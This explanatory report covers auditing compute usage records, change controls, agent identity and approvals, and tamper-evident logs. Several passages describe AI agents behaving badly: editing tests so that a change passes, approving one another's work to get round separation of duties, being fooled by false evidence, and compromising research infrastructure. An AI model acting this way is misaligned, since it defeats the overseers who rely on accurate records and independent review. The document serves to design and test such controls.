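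The auditor selects 25 of the 1,900 deployments at random. For each one, the auditor looks for an approval from an authorized person dated before the deployment, reads the test results, and compares the names of the author, the approver and the deployer. Twenty-four deployments pass. The remaining one, a small change to a monitoring script, has no approval.

One failure in 25 is 4 percent, which would project to 76 of the 1,900 changes. But the sample is small, so at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as 17.6 percent, or about 330 changes. Even with no failures in the sample, the true rate could have been as high as about 11 percent. GAO requires auditors who sample statistically to decide in advance what counts as a failure and what rate they can tolerate. If this auditor had set the limit at 12 percent, the sample would have passed with no failures but fails with one.

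A second sample of 25 might narrow the estimate but wouldn't explain the failure, so the auditor asks the team what happened and checks the answer against the deployment records. An engineer had used the emergency route, which skips approval so that staff can repair a fault at night. This is normal, provided that someone reviews the change soon afterwards. The IT Governance Institute also has auditors check that the engineer's emergency access ended after a set time. Nobody had reviewed this change, so the auditor needs to see every change that took the same route.

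### When the repository enforces approval

The company stores its code in a repository whose main branch is the version that goes live. Branch protection is a repository setting that rejects any change to that branch until another person has approved it and the automatic tests have passed. This is an automated control that doesn't rely on people to follow the rule, so auditors need to test it only once if the setting stayed on.

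To test the design, the auditor reads the settings, checking in particular whether an approval lapses when the author adds more code, whether administrators can bypass the rule, and whether the deployment system accepts code from an unprotected branch, which would make the protection easy to avoid. The auditor then submits a harmless change without approval and checks that the repository rejects it. To test operation over the quarter, the auditor examines the history of the settings, the list of bypasses, and a list of everyone who could change the settings. GAO likewise tells auditors to inspect the configuration of development tools and the access to them.

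Branch protection only requires that someone click the approval button. Two colleagues can approve each other's work without reading it, and one person with two accounts can approve their own. The control is also weaker if one AI agent wrote the code and another approved it. The auditor can check how long reviewers took and whether they ever asked for changes, but a quick approval of a two-line change may be sound.

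On this cluster the protection stayed on all quarter, and the only way around it was the emergency route. The repository lists 31 emergency changes, nine of which nobody reviewed afterwards. The true rate of unapproved changes was nine in 1,900, or about 0.5 percent, compared with 4 percent in the sample. The auditor was lucky to find one, since a random sample of 25 would miss all nine about 89 percent of the time.

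The auditor reads the code of all nine changes. Seven have nothing to do with job records, and one only extends a time limit in SlurmDBD. The last, made in the early hours of 19 August, is in the export program. Before this change, the program stopped with an error when a project account had no category; afterwards, it skipped that account's jobs and continued.

### Exports, logs, clocks and backups

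Operations controls keep the systems running and recording. The table sets out the tests for four of them.

| System | Risk | Control | Test of design | Test of operation | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly export | Jobs never reach the reporting table | A failed export alerts the engineer on duty | Break an export on a test system and see whether the alert arrives | List all 92 nights and follow each failure to its repair | Run history, alerts, repair records |
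| Log collector | Nobody can tell who used which rights | An alert goes out when entries stop arriving | Stop the collector on a test machine | Search each machine's entries for empty hours | Hourly counts, outage reports |
| Clocks | Run times are wrong, or events appear in the wrong order | All machines follow one reference clock | Read the time settings and see who can change them | Inspect drift alarms and compare times for the same event on two machines | Settings, drift readings |
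| Backups | The company loses records or restores old ones | Daily backups and a quarterly trial restore | Check what the backups cover and who can delete them | Restore one on a separate server and compare it with live data | Restore log, list of differences |

The export failed once, on the night of 18 August. The alert arrived and an engineer repaired the program within the hour, so the control worked as the company had designed it. That repair was the unapproved change that made the program skip jobs. The export finished without an error every night after that, but this is no evidence that the table was complete.

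A log outage weakens other tests. Suppose a full disk stopped the collector for six hours on 22 August. The auditor could then say only that the contractor's account was idle while the collector was running, not that it was idle all quarter. Login records on the machines may fill the gap, though the administrators of those machines can usually edit them. GAO has auditors check that the log storage is large enough and that somebody dealt with each failure promptly.

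Clock errors have little effect on a compute total. If one machine stamps both the start and the end of a job, a clock that is always five minutes slow doesn't affect the run time. It only moves five minutes of work across the boundary between quarters, which is about 417 chip-hours if all 5,000 chips are busy. A clock that jumps an hour in the middle of a 512-chip job adds or removes 512 chip-hours. Clocks matter more for the access tests, because an auditor can't match a login on one server to an edit on another if the servers' clocks differ by more than the time between the two events.

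The trial restore can also help detect altered records. Records of finished jobs should rarely change, so any difference between the August backup and the live database points to a later edit. Comparing the two would have revealed the 17 altered jobs even if the command log had been lost. This works best if the people who can edit the database can't also edit the backups.

The auditor should also check automatic deletion. SchedMD says that when a site sets Slurm to purge old jobs, Slurm does not archive them by default. A two-month limit would delete July's jobs on 1 October, probably before the auditor arrived. A site can also replace Slurm's archiving routine with a script that moves records out of the database, and the auditor should include that script in the change tests. After a real restore, the auditor recounts the jobs, because SchedMD warns that mixing ordinary database copies with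 Slurm's archive files can leave gaps or duplicates.

### From job records to the published total

Job records can be lost at any stage between the scheduler and the report. The usual control is a reconciliation, in which somebody regularly compares the number of records and their total at each stage and explains any difference. To test it, the auditor would check that the comparison covers every stage, repeat some of the quarter's comparisons, and keep the results. This company does no reconciliation, and GAO calls a missing control of this kind a deficiency in design. Because there is no control operation to test, the auditor does the reconciliation instead.

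To test whether the accounting database is complete, an auditor needs a job count from the scheduler that doesn't come from that database. Slurm can write a short completion record for each finished job to a text file, in addition to sending the full record to SlurmDBD. SchedMD calls the extra file "probably redundant" for a site with a working accounting database, but an auditor needs that redundancy. The check is limited because the same controller produces both records, so a fault or a deliberate change there would affect both.

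| Stage | Job runs | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Completion file | 48,210 | 9,642,300 |
| Accounting database | 48,198 | 9,640,000 |
| Reporting table | 47,786 | 9,110,000 |

The auditor checks that both the job counts and the total chip-hours match, because an edit that reduced a job's recorded size would leave the count unchanged, and two errors could cancel out in the chip-hour total.

The first gap is 12 jobs with missing records. SlurmDBD was down for part of 9 September, long enough for the controller to drop some records. The missing 2,300 chip-hours are about 0.02 percent of the total, so the auditor notes the cause and does not investigate further.

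The second gap is 412 jobs totaling 530,000 chip-hours, or 5.5 percent of the database's total. The jobs belong to two projects that opened in mid-August, whose accounts nobody had added to the table of categories, and the export program had been skipping them since 19 August. If the criteria set materiality at 5 percent, the published figure is materially wrong, even though nobody falsified anything and the export finished without an error every night.

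The auditor asks the company to add the missing categories, repeat the export, recover the 12 dropped jobs and correct the figure to about 9.64 million. The auditor might still give a clean conclusion on the corrected total, having recalculated it from the accounting database and learned why the first one was wrong. An opinion that the controls worked would be much harder to justify, because an unreviewed change caused a material error and the company had no reconciliation that would have caught it.

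The auditor first runs the company's query on a read-only copy of the reporting table and gets 9.11 million, so the published figure came from that query. The auditor then writes a new query from the written criteria, without looking at the company's version, runs it on the accounting database and gets 9.64 million. Comparing the two results by month and project shows that the missing projects account for the whole difference.

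This agreement shows only that the query handles situations that arose during the quarter, so the auditor also inspects its filters and runs it on invented records with a known answer. These can include jobs 4101, 4102 and 4103, because a query that counts job 4101's June hours or leaves out the crashed job won't return the correct 5,984 chip-hours. Adding a requeued job shows whether the query counts both runs. The auditor keeps both queries, the invented records, the results and a copy of the data.

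Project labels are harder to test because no formula gives the correct label. When a researcher submits a job without naming an account, Slurm uses the researcher's default account, and one command can change the default for many people at once. The auditor can therefore begin with jobs that ran under default accounts, where careless labels are most likely, and then compare the labels of the largest jobs with what those jobs ran. If the cluster stores job scripts, they are good evidence unless someone has used the new options to purge them. Some sites also tag jobs with a second label, called a "wckey" in Slurm. If a job has an evaluation account and a pretraining wckey, the auditor should ask why.

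### What changes when the company rents the cluster

If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider controls the building, the hardware and perhaps the scheduler. The company's auditor usually can't test the provider's controls directly and relies on a report from the provider's own auditor. The IT Governance Institute recommended such reports in 2004, when Americans called them SAS 70 reports, after an auditing standard. They are now called System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports.

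A SOC 1 report covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. It may include the metering used for billing, which is the closest thing to a chip-hour count. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the provider chooses, other subjects such as availability and processing integrity (whether processing is complete, accurate and timely). A SOC 2 report on security alone contains no conclusion about whether the provider counts chip-hours correctly.

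Both reports come in two types. Type 1 covers the design of the controls on a single date, and type 2 also covers how they worked over a period. GAO requires auditors to have a type 2 report if they want to rely on the provider's controls. They must also check the report's dates, its tests and any failures the provider's auditor found. A report can reach a favourable conclusion overall and still list a failed control that matters to a particular customer.

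A provider's report may not cover the quarter for which a company publishes a figure. A report for the year to 30 June, for example, contains no evidence about July to September. Providers often fill the gap with a letter saying that their controls haven't changed, but this is only a written statement from management. The report that covers those months may arrive long after the company has published its figure.

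A company that rents out GPUs may itself rent space in another firm's data centre. The GPU company's report can include the data centre's controls, or it can describe the data centre's service and leave the controls out, which is called the carve-out method. If the excluded controls matter, the customer's auditor has to get evidence about them separately, for example from the data centre's own report.

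SOC reports also list controls that the provider expects its customers to operate. For a rented cluster, these would typically include approving the customer's own administrators, removing access for people who leave and turning on logging. GAO has the auditor test the relevant ones, because the provider's controls may not work without them. If the customer runs Slurm on rented machines, the customer remains responsible for nearly everything in the invented example, including the export program, the categories and the query. If the provider runs the scheduler as a service, its staff can write to the accounting database, so the auditor also needs evidence about their access.

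The provider's bill can confirm how many hours the company rented the chips, but not whether jobs ran on them.

If the report leaves too many questions unanswered, GAO suggests asking the provider for specific information through the customer's management, having the provider's auditor do extra tests, or visiting and testing the controls directly. A small customer is unlikely to get the extra tests or the visit. A developer that rents tens of thousands of chips has more bargaining power, which it can best use before signing the contract.

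## What changes when AI agents hold accounts and write the code?

An engineer repairing a failed export at night caused the 19 August fault, which made the export program skip two projects' jobs. An AI agent could easily have made the same change. An agent told to stop the export from failing might make the program ignore the error. If a test then failed because jobs were missing, the agent might edit the test too.

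Change controls require a second person to approve each change, so a mistake gets through only if both people miss it, and fraud usually requires them to collude. Where agents write most of the code, one engineer can have an agent write a change, another agent review it and a third deploy it. The deployment record then shows three names, although one person gave all the instructions.

AI agents may maintain the same systems that measure their usage. OpenAI says its researchers' coding agents are good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and it used an "agentic classifier" to measure how often agents succeeded at their tasks. An agent cleaning up a harness's code could change how the harness counts waiting time, which would change the published agent-hours without anyone intending it.

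### Whose account did the agent use?

A coding agent often works under the login of the person who started it. The scheduler then records the agent's jobs under that person's name, and the command log can't show whether the person or the agent issued a command. On the example cluster, 14 accounts could write to the accounting database or the log store. If some of their owners use coding agents, the auditor's list still has 14 accounts, but nobody knows how many programs can alter job records.

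Shared accounts also make it hard to tell who took an action. In a teaching case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a mail gateway shows an email sent from an agent's account, but the agent's own log has no record of it. A person could have used the same account, so the auditor can't conclude that the agent sent the email.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on agent identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent have exactly one identifier, tied to a cryptographic key, and that credentials should expire quickly. The draft advises against static API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, because they don't establish who is using them. The language model must never have access to the credentials, since hostile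 text in its input could cause it to reveal them. When an agent acts for a user, its access token identifies both, so a log could show that a particular agent submitted job 4102 on behalf of a particular researcher.

An IETF working group has since adopted the draft from Kasselman and colleagues, but it is still a work in progress and isn't binding. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a related draft from Anthropic, covers platforms that host many agents for each customer. It gives each agent an identifier that the platform can't reassign. Otherwise, the same name in July's and September's logs could refer to two different agents.

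Access reviews have to change as well. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from an audit firm, has auditors check whether a company's existing reviews cover agents. Some agents are built into an application, some operate it through its ordinary screens, and others connect through a programming interface, so one list of accounts may not include them all. A quarterly review is also a poor fit for an agent that exists for an hour. The auditor would do better to test which rights the credential-issuing service can grant, who can change its rules, and whether the credentials expire.

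### Subagents and inherited rights

A subagent that runs in its parent's session can usually do whatever the parent can, and the parent can often do whatever the user can. If a database administrator's agent starts a subagent only to summarise error messages, that subagent could also overwrite job records.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system that would prevent this. A person signs a "mandate", which states the tools an agent may use, the limits on each argument, the expiry date and the person the agent acts for. A separate program checks every tool call against the mandate and blocks calls that don't fit. The agent may issue sub-mandates to other agents, but these can only narrow its rights. If the parent may submit jobs of up to 64 chips until Friday, its subagent can't submit a 512-chip job or work on Saturday. If the parent needs human confirmation for an action, the subagent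 needs it too.

The system is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no test results. The design also leaves open how quotas work when an agent delegates, which matters a great deal for compute. If an agent with a quota of 1,000 chip-hours gives each of ten subagents the same quota, no subagent has more than its parent, but together they could use 10,000 chip-hours. An auditor would need to check that all the subagents draw on one shared quota.

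### Does approval by a second agent count?

Software can enforce a rule that nobody approves their own work. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling the documents that agents rely on, requires the author and the approver of a version to be different "principals". The system that changes a document's status enforces this rule, so a faulty user interface can't bypass it. But if agents count as principals, two agents started by the same engineer would satisfy the rule. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis that makes the same objection, that although people can't approve their own requests, agents can do so by routing them through one another.

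Even agents with different operators may make the same mistakes. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested AI approvers of payments and found that false evidence could fool every approver that read it. It is therefore safer to count independent sources of evidence than votes. For the export program, a second agent that read only the author's description of the repair would have added little, but one that compared job counts in the accounting database and the reporting table would have found the missing jobs.

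The auditor also needs evidence that the review happened. According to *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), a review by another provider's model is trustworthy only if the model received the complete material, returned a usable response and was independent in both provider and resource pool. In a synthetic test, the system could count a cancelled review as a completed one.

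AI reviewers are also inconsistent, so a single test can't cover a whole quarter as it can for an ordinary automated control. Jing had three language models judge 150 proposed actions five times each. Repeated runs agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The models also allowed 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations, although their instructions required explicit approval for them. The test covered commands and file changes, so an AI code reviewer might do better. The auditor would still have to sample its decisions across the quarter, as with a human reviewer, and find out which model version and instructions were in use.

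Fixed rules outside the model are easier to test. Jing built a gate that checks proposed actions without using a language model, and a sandbox that limits what a running program can reach. Together they cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3 percent to 7.7 percent. Without the sandbox, the rate was 30.8 percent. The full system also refused 11.1 percent of harmless tasks. The study did not cover collusion between agents, so it doesn't show whether one agent can safely approve another's work.

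Human approval of every change may not be practical either. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday, people could not closely read everything the agents produce. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) argues that approving a change isn't the same as controlling it, and recommends keeping agent-written changes small enough for one reviewer to read. An agent can also edit the tests its change must pass, so the paper suggests naming a human owner for the test files. These proposals rest on philosophical arguments, and nobody has tested them with software teams.

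An auditor can treat a second agent's review as a useful automated check, but it isn't separation of duties if whoever operates the agent that wrote the code can also choose the reviewer's model, instructions or evidence. For the programs behind a published figure, a company should require approval from a person outside the team that the figure measures. On the example cluster, these would be the harness's logging code, the export program, the table of categories and the report query. They are a small part of the company's code, so this should be practical even if agents review most of the rest.

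### What an approval has to record

Agents also take actions that involve no code change, such as launching a job, and a company might say that a person approves each one. Zhao and colleagues examine a similar claim by a fictional firm, that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy covers emails with attachments, each of which must fall within a grant, a permission that a separate authorization server issues after a signed-in person approves it. The grant specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash.

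For one email, the records agree. The authorization server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and hash. Another email went to a press address on 6 March. The gateway logged its delivery, but the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, has no matching grant, and the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its chat window. That one email contradicts the firm's claim. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, which therefore shows only that the interface logged an event under the user's name.

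The IETF draft likewise states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent must not treat them as sufficient and should instead have the authorization server obtain the user's approval, for example through a notification on the user's phone.

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect. If independent records don't show such an approval for every action, an auditor can't conclude from them that the company followed the policy. They prove this by comparing two possible histories with identical records, one in which a person approved the action and one in which nobody did. Any rule that relies only on the records must return the same verdict for both, so a verdict that the company complied would be wrong in the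 second. A record is "independent" here if neither the agent nor the team running it controls the record, and they assume that whoever does control it records events accurately.

For a cluster job, the important arguments include the number of chips, the time limit, the account and a hash of the job script. If a researcher approves "run the evaluation for ten hours" and the grant omits the number of chips, the grant would cover both a 64-chip job that uses 640 chip-hours and a 512-chip job that uses 5,120. The approval must include the account if the company makes a claim about how much compute goes to each purpose.

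The approval must also apply to the file that runs. The first version of Jing's system checked only a description of the action, so a file could change after approval and still run. A later version let some approvals be reused. The final version ties each approval to the exact contents of the file and allows that approval to be used only once.

People can approve jobs in batches. For example, one grant could cover 50 runs of the same script, each on eight chips. Zhao and colleagues favour this because constant requests may lead people to approve by habit.

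The IETF draft's minimum audit fields include the agent, the user, the requested action and the authorization decision, but not the action's arguments. A company could therefore follow the draft and record only that an agent had permission to submit a job, without recording the job's size.

Even a complete grant doesn't show what the approver understood. Independence is also limited because the hypothetical firm runs its own authorization server. A separate identity team can keep an agent's operator from inventing approvals, but it offers little protection against senior managers who control both teams.

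### Keeping the log store out of agents' reach

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. A container is an isolated environment in which a program runs. The company later restored the service with significant additional restrictions.

The incident shows why auditors shouldn't rely only on lists of the rights a company granted. An agent that compromises a system may gain rights that no manager approved and that don't appear in any access review. The log store therefore needs its own credentials and administrators, and the machines where agents work should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them. These machines should send each entry immediately, so that somebody who later takes over a machine can't rewrite its past entries. Jing's design likewise keeps the gate,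 its policy and its log where the agent can't write to them.

If the administrators of the log store and the database use the same agent platform, an attacker who compromised that platform could reach both systems, which would no longer be separate in practice. The log store's administrators should therefore either work without agents or limit their agents to read-only access.

To test this, an auditor can list the credentials available in an agent's environment and try to alter a dummy log entry from a test session. After an incident, the auditor should ask which logs survived the shutdown and whether anyone copied them before the rebuild.

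### Where current guidance is thin

COSO, a group of five American accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) extends that framework to AI systems. Under this guidance, companies should control access and changes to models, prompts and their settings as they would for any other IT asset. The people who configure an AI system should not also approve its output. Where the effects are significant, companies should keep enough information for an investigation, such as prompts, outputs, model versions and parameters. The guidance also recommends testing whether task routing in agents' multi-step workflows creates conflicts between duties.

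The COSO guidance gives less detail on agents approving other agents. It calls for independent validation of AI-related changes, which can be "human or automated", but gives no test of when an automated validator is independent. It also doesn't explain how to issue an agent's credentials or limit its subagents. It leaves traditional IT general controls to existing guidance, although agents now use the systems those controls protect. KPMG (2026) notes that the COSO document is supporting guidance, which carries less authority than COSO's formal frameworks. The IETF draft covers credentials in detail but leaves access policies and compliance criteria to each organisation, so the auditor and the company would have to agree on them before testing.

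Many developers also don't keep the records that an auditor would need. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20 percent logged or audited the agents' actions. The study recommends separate checks for code and for actions. If an agent deletes job records with a direct database command, the code repository contains no change to review.

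## How does a tamper-evident log expose later changes, and to whom?

If an agent or administrator deletes job records directly from the database, an auditor can find the deletion only by comparing the database with another record of the same jobs that whoever deleted them couldn't alter without detection. The company can keep that second record on storage that doesn't allow changes, or in a log whose check values no longer match if someone changes an entry.

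### Storage that refuses changes

Write-once storage accepts new data but doesn't let anyone overwrite or erase it. Early versions were optical discs that a laser could mark only once. Cloud providers now sell a software version, which blocks anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. If the cluster copied each finished job's record to such storage, somebody who later changed job 4101's record from 512 chips to 51 in the accounting database couldn't make the same change in the copy.

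How well write-once storage protects a log depends on who controls the disc or the service. A company that owns the disc can burn a new one with the altered record and destroy the original, and an auditor who arrives later can't tell that the disc was replaced. With a cloud service, the auditor relies on the provider's software, its clock and its rules for what happens to locked files when a customer closes an account. Write-once storage therefore protects well against staff who can edit the database but don't control the storage, but only weakly against the company itself.

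*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that prevent later changes by sending every event to protected storage before the machine may continue. These systems need special hardware and slow a busy machine considerably, so most recent designs detect changes rather than prevent them.

### Chaining the records together

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

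h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Racioppi's Mandato uses this formula for its log of agents' tool calls.

Real hashes are very long numbers, so this example uses a toy function to make the arithmetic easier to follow. Each record r_i is just the job's chip count, h_0 is 0, and each new value h_i is the remainder after dividing 7 × h_{i−1} + r_i by 997.

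| Job | Chips | Calculation | Chain value | Value if job 4101 had 51 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | 512 | 7 × 0 + 512 = 512 | 512 | 51 |
| 4102 | 64 | 7 × 512 + 64 = 3,648 | 657 | 421 |
| 4103 | 256 | 7 × 657 + 256 = 4,855 | 867 | 212 |

If someone changes only the 512 to 51, the record no longer matches its chain value. If they then correct that value to 51, the next one no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. The toy function is easy to cheat, because raising job 4102 to 300 chips would bring the second value back to 657. Nobody has published a practical way to make such a compensating change with SHA-256, the hash function that most of the systems below use.

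An operator who holds the only copy of the log can change job 4101, recompute the hashes 51, 421 and 212, and hand over a log that passes every check. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, built a hash-chained log of coding agents' work, and their program verified about 126,000 events per second. Recomputing a chain takes about as much work as verifying it, so an operator could rewrite the example cluster's 48,198 job records for the quarter in under a second.

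Only someone who wrote down 867 before the change can detect the rewritten chain. That person doesn't need the records, because 867 commits to all three. The log's security therefore depends on someone other than the operator having that number, usually as a checkpoint, a signed hash that fixes the log's whole contents at one moment.

### Keys that an intruder can't run backwards

In 1999 the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a way to protect entries on a machine that somebody later breaks into. The machine and a trusted outsider start with the same secret key. The machine uses the key to compute a tag for the first record, then replaces the key with a hash of itself before it handles the next:

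K_{i+1} = H(K_i)

An intruder who takes over the machine at noon finds the noon key and can forge tags from then on, but can't recover the morning's keys, because each key is a hash of the one before it and reversing a hash is infeasible. Cryptographers call this forward security. An outsider who still has the first key can derive the later ones, recompute every tag, and find a mismatch if a morning record has changed.

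This scheme would help after an incident like OpenAI's in July, because entries made before the break-in could still be checked. It would do much less against a dishonest company, which could keep a copy of the first key and use it to forge any tag.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues point out that many loggers queue entries and process them a little later, which gives a fast attacker time to alter the queue. Their system, Nitro, computes the tag as soon as the event occurs. They also describe a truncation attack on systems that store readable tags beside the records. The attacker deletes the latest records and presents the last surviving tag as the current one. Nitro encrypts the tags it stores, so the attacker has no valid old tag to present.

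### Trusted timestamps

A company can also send the latest chain value to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the time. Racioppi plans to do this for Mandato's checkpoints, eventually with "qualified" timestamps, which EU law presumes accurate unless someone shows otherwise. If an authority stamped 867 on 3 July, the three records used to compute it existed by that date.

But the company could have had both 867 and 212 stamped on 3 July, then shown whichever suited it in October. Both stamps would be genuine, because the authority signs any hash it receives without comparing it with earlier ones. To rule this out, someone has to keep the last checkpoint and demand proof that the next one extends it. With a hash chain, that proof is long because the checker needs every record in between.

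### A tree of hashes, worked by hand

A Merkle tree makes the proof short. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains, the tree head. Adding a fourth job, 4104, with 128 chips, and combining each pair as 7 × left + right with the same division by 997, gives this tree:

```
             537
           /     \
        657       923
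       /   \     /   \
     512    64 256   128
    4101  4102 4103  4104
```

The left pair gives 7 × 512 + 64 = 3,648, which leaves a remainder of 657. The right pair gives 7 × 256 + 128 = 1,920, which leaves 923. Together they give 7 × 657 + 923 = 5,522, which leaves 537.

Suppose an auditor holds only the tree head, 537, and wants to check that job 4103 is in the log with 256 chips. The operator supplies an inclusion proof containing the values the auditor can't compute alone, 128 (the neighbour) and 657 (the other half of the tree). The auditor combines 256 with 128 to get 923, then 657 with 923 to get 537, which matches the tree head. If the operator had claimed 25 chips for job 4103, the same steps would have produced 914 instead of 537.

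A consistency proof shows that a later log contains an earlier one unchanged. When the log had three entries, its tree head was 867, the combination of 657 and 256. To show that the log with the new head, 537, still contains those entries, the operator supplies 256, 128 and 657. The auditor combines 657 with 256 to get the old head, 867. The auditor then combines 256 with 128 to get 923, and 657 with 923 to get the new head, 537. If the operator had reduced the chip count recorded for job 4101 to 51 in the meantime, the new head would be 879, and no correctly computed set of values would produce both 867 and 879.

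Unlike the toy tree, real trees mark records and pairs of hashes differently. Under the RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a published internet standard, the operator puts one marker byte in front of a record before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair. Without the markers, an operator could pass off a pair of hashes as a record. The auditor receives only the hash of job 4104, not the record, so checking one job reveals nothing about its neighbours.

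The proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. A tree with about a million (2^20) entries has 20 levels, so an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

The tree has the same weakness as the chain if nobody outside keeps a copy of its head. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* warns that without a historical record of tree heads, an operator could alter a record and recalculate the whole tree without detection.

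In an append-only log, staff correct a mistake by adding a new entry. On the example cluster, an engineer overwrote the GPU counts for 17 jobs. A log would have kept both the original entries and the corrections. The accounting database could stay editable, since the auditor would compare its contents with the log.

### A log run by someone nobody trusts

Schneier and Kelsey's method assumes that the machine can be trusted until somebody breaks into it. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 paper, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, instead treats the party that runs the log, called the logger, as dishonest from the start. Clients send events to the logger, and auditors demand proofs from it. After each event, the logger returns a signed commitment to the entire log so far. The client must pass this commitment to the auditors immediately, so that the client and the logger can't later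 agree to roll the log back.

Clients must still behave honestly while inserting an event, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. The first condition is a problem for an AI developer's own records because the company that runs the log also runs the client, which would be the scheduler or the agent harness.

Crosby and Wallach tested their design on four million log messages from 13 university servers, replayed 20 times to make 80 million. On a single processor core, their program added 1,750 events per second. Signing took 83 percent of the time, and moving the signing to other machines would have raised the rate to 10,500 events per second. A proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3,100 bytes, whereas a hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. The tree added 13.6 gigabytes of storage to the 14.0 gigabytes of messages. The program could produce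 8,600 proofs per second for recent events but only 32 per second for events from anywhere in the log, because it had to fetch old data from disk.

They warn mainly that if a log's operator knows nobody will check a particular commitment, it can tamper with the events under it, so every commitment must have some chance of being audited. Random checks are more likely to catch repeated tampering than a single falsification. An auditor who checks 1 percent of commitments has about a 95 percent chance of catching a company that falsified 300 of them, but only a 1 percent chance if it falsified one. A cluster that issues a checkpoint every hour produces only 2,208 in a 92-day quarter, so the auditor can easily check the consistency of all of them.

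Each node in the same tree can also store an attribute that summarises the events beneath it, such as the largest value or whether any event is flagged. The hashes cover these attributes too, so an auditor can ask for all flagged events and verify that the list omits none. Crosby and Wallach allow any fixed rule for combining attributes, so a node could also hold the sum of the chip-hours below it. For jobs 4101 to 4103, the top node would commit the company to a total of 5,984 chip-hours as well as to the records.

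### What such logs cost to run today

Engineers have recently built tamper-evident logs for AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that records each tool call with its approval and effects. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a log of the decisions made by a policy checker that allows or blocks AI requests. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, which records agents' actions on a personal computer. *Proof of Execution* (2026) tests a gateway that agents' actions must pass through.

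| Source | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging |
| Beshane | Median of 142 microseconds per decision, or 16 milliseconds if the program waits for the disk |
| Zhang | Median below 1.3 milliseconds per action, with about 400 actions per second |
| *Proof of Execution* | 65.9 percent longer for one minimal task, 4.4 percent longer for a batch of 50 in parallel |
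| Khan and K S | A log 20 percent the size of the agents' raw transcripts |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the machines and the contents of the records differ. They do show that the time logging takes is a poor reason not to keep such a log. An agent's tool call often takes seconds, so even 16 milliseconds adds little. The delay is trivial for the cluster's scheduler, which handled 48,210 job runs in a quarter, or one every 165 seconds on average.

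Volume is a bigger problem for agents. If 10,000 agents each make a tool call every five seconds, the log receives 2,000 events per second. Beshane's program handled about 27,000 per second when it didn't wait for the disk but only about 240 when it did, and adding processor threads didn't help because a single queue kept the entries in order. A developer running that many agents would have to split the log or write to disk in batches. Splitting the log gives the auditor several logs to track, and batching leaves entries at risk of being lost in a crash for longer.

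Overload can also make a log drop entries. In stress tests by Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, an earlier tamper-evident system called QuickLog2 lost between 31 and 98 percent of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2 percent. An event lost before the program computes its tag or hash leaves no mismatch, and one lost afterwards makes an honest log look falsified. An auditor should therefore ask whether the log lost entries on the cluster's busiest day.

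### Who keeps the checkpoints

A witness is a party outside the log's operator that stores or co-signs checkpoints. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for this exchange, has the witness work as follows:

1. The operator sends a new signed checkpoint, the size of the log at the last checkpoint the witness co-signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness verifies the operator's signature with a key it already holds.
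3. It checks that the stated old size matches its own record.
4. It verifies the consistency proof.
5. It stores the new checkpoint and only then returns its own signature, with the time.

A witness that had co-signed 867 for the toy log would accept 537 as the next head and refuse 879. The witness has to compare the new checkpoint with its stored one and save the new one in a single uninterrupted step. If it handled two requests at the same time, the older checkpoint could overwrite the newer one, and the operator could then replace the entries added between them.

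The witness never sees the records, which makes the arrangement practical for a secretive company. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an early internet draft and not a standard, proposes it for private logs, including records of agents' actions. The checkpoints reveal only the log's size and how often the company issues them. A company that considers even its number of jobs sensitive could add dummy entries, but the auditor would then need a way to recognise them.

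Under Mih's rules, a company that claims to have witnesses must name them, and a witness the company runs itself counts only as a replica. The audit firm is an obvious candidate because it is already supposed to be independent, and 2,208 checkpoints would take very little space. A witness appointed in October can't vouch for July's records, so a company that wants assurance over a quarter's figures has to arrange for witnesses before the quarter starts.

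### Different logs for different readers

A single witness can't rule out a split view, in which the operator keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different readers. The auditor might see a log in which job 4101 used 512 chips while a regulator sees one in which it used 51. Each version is internally consistent, so both readers' checks succeed.

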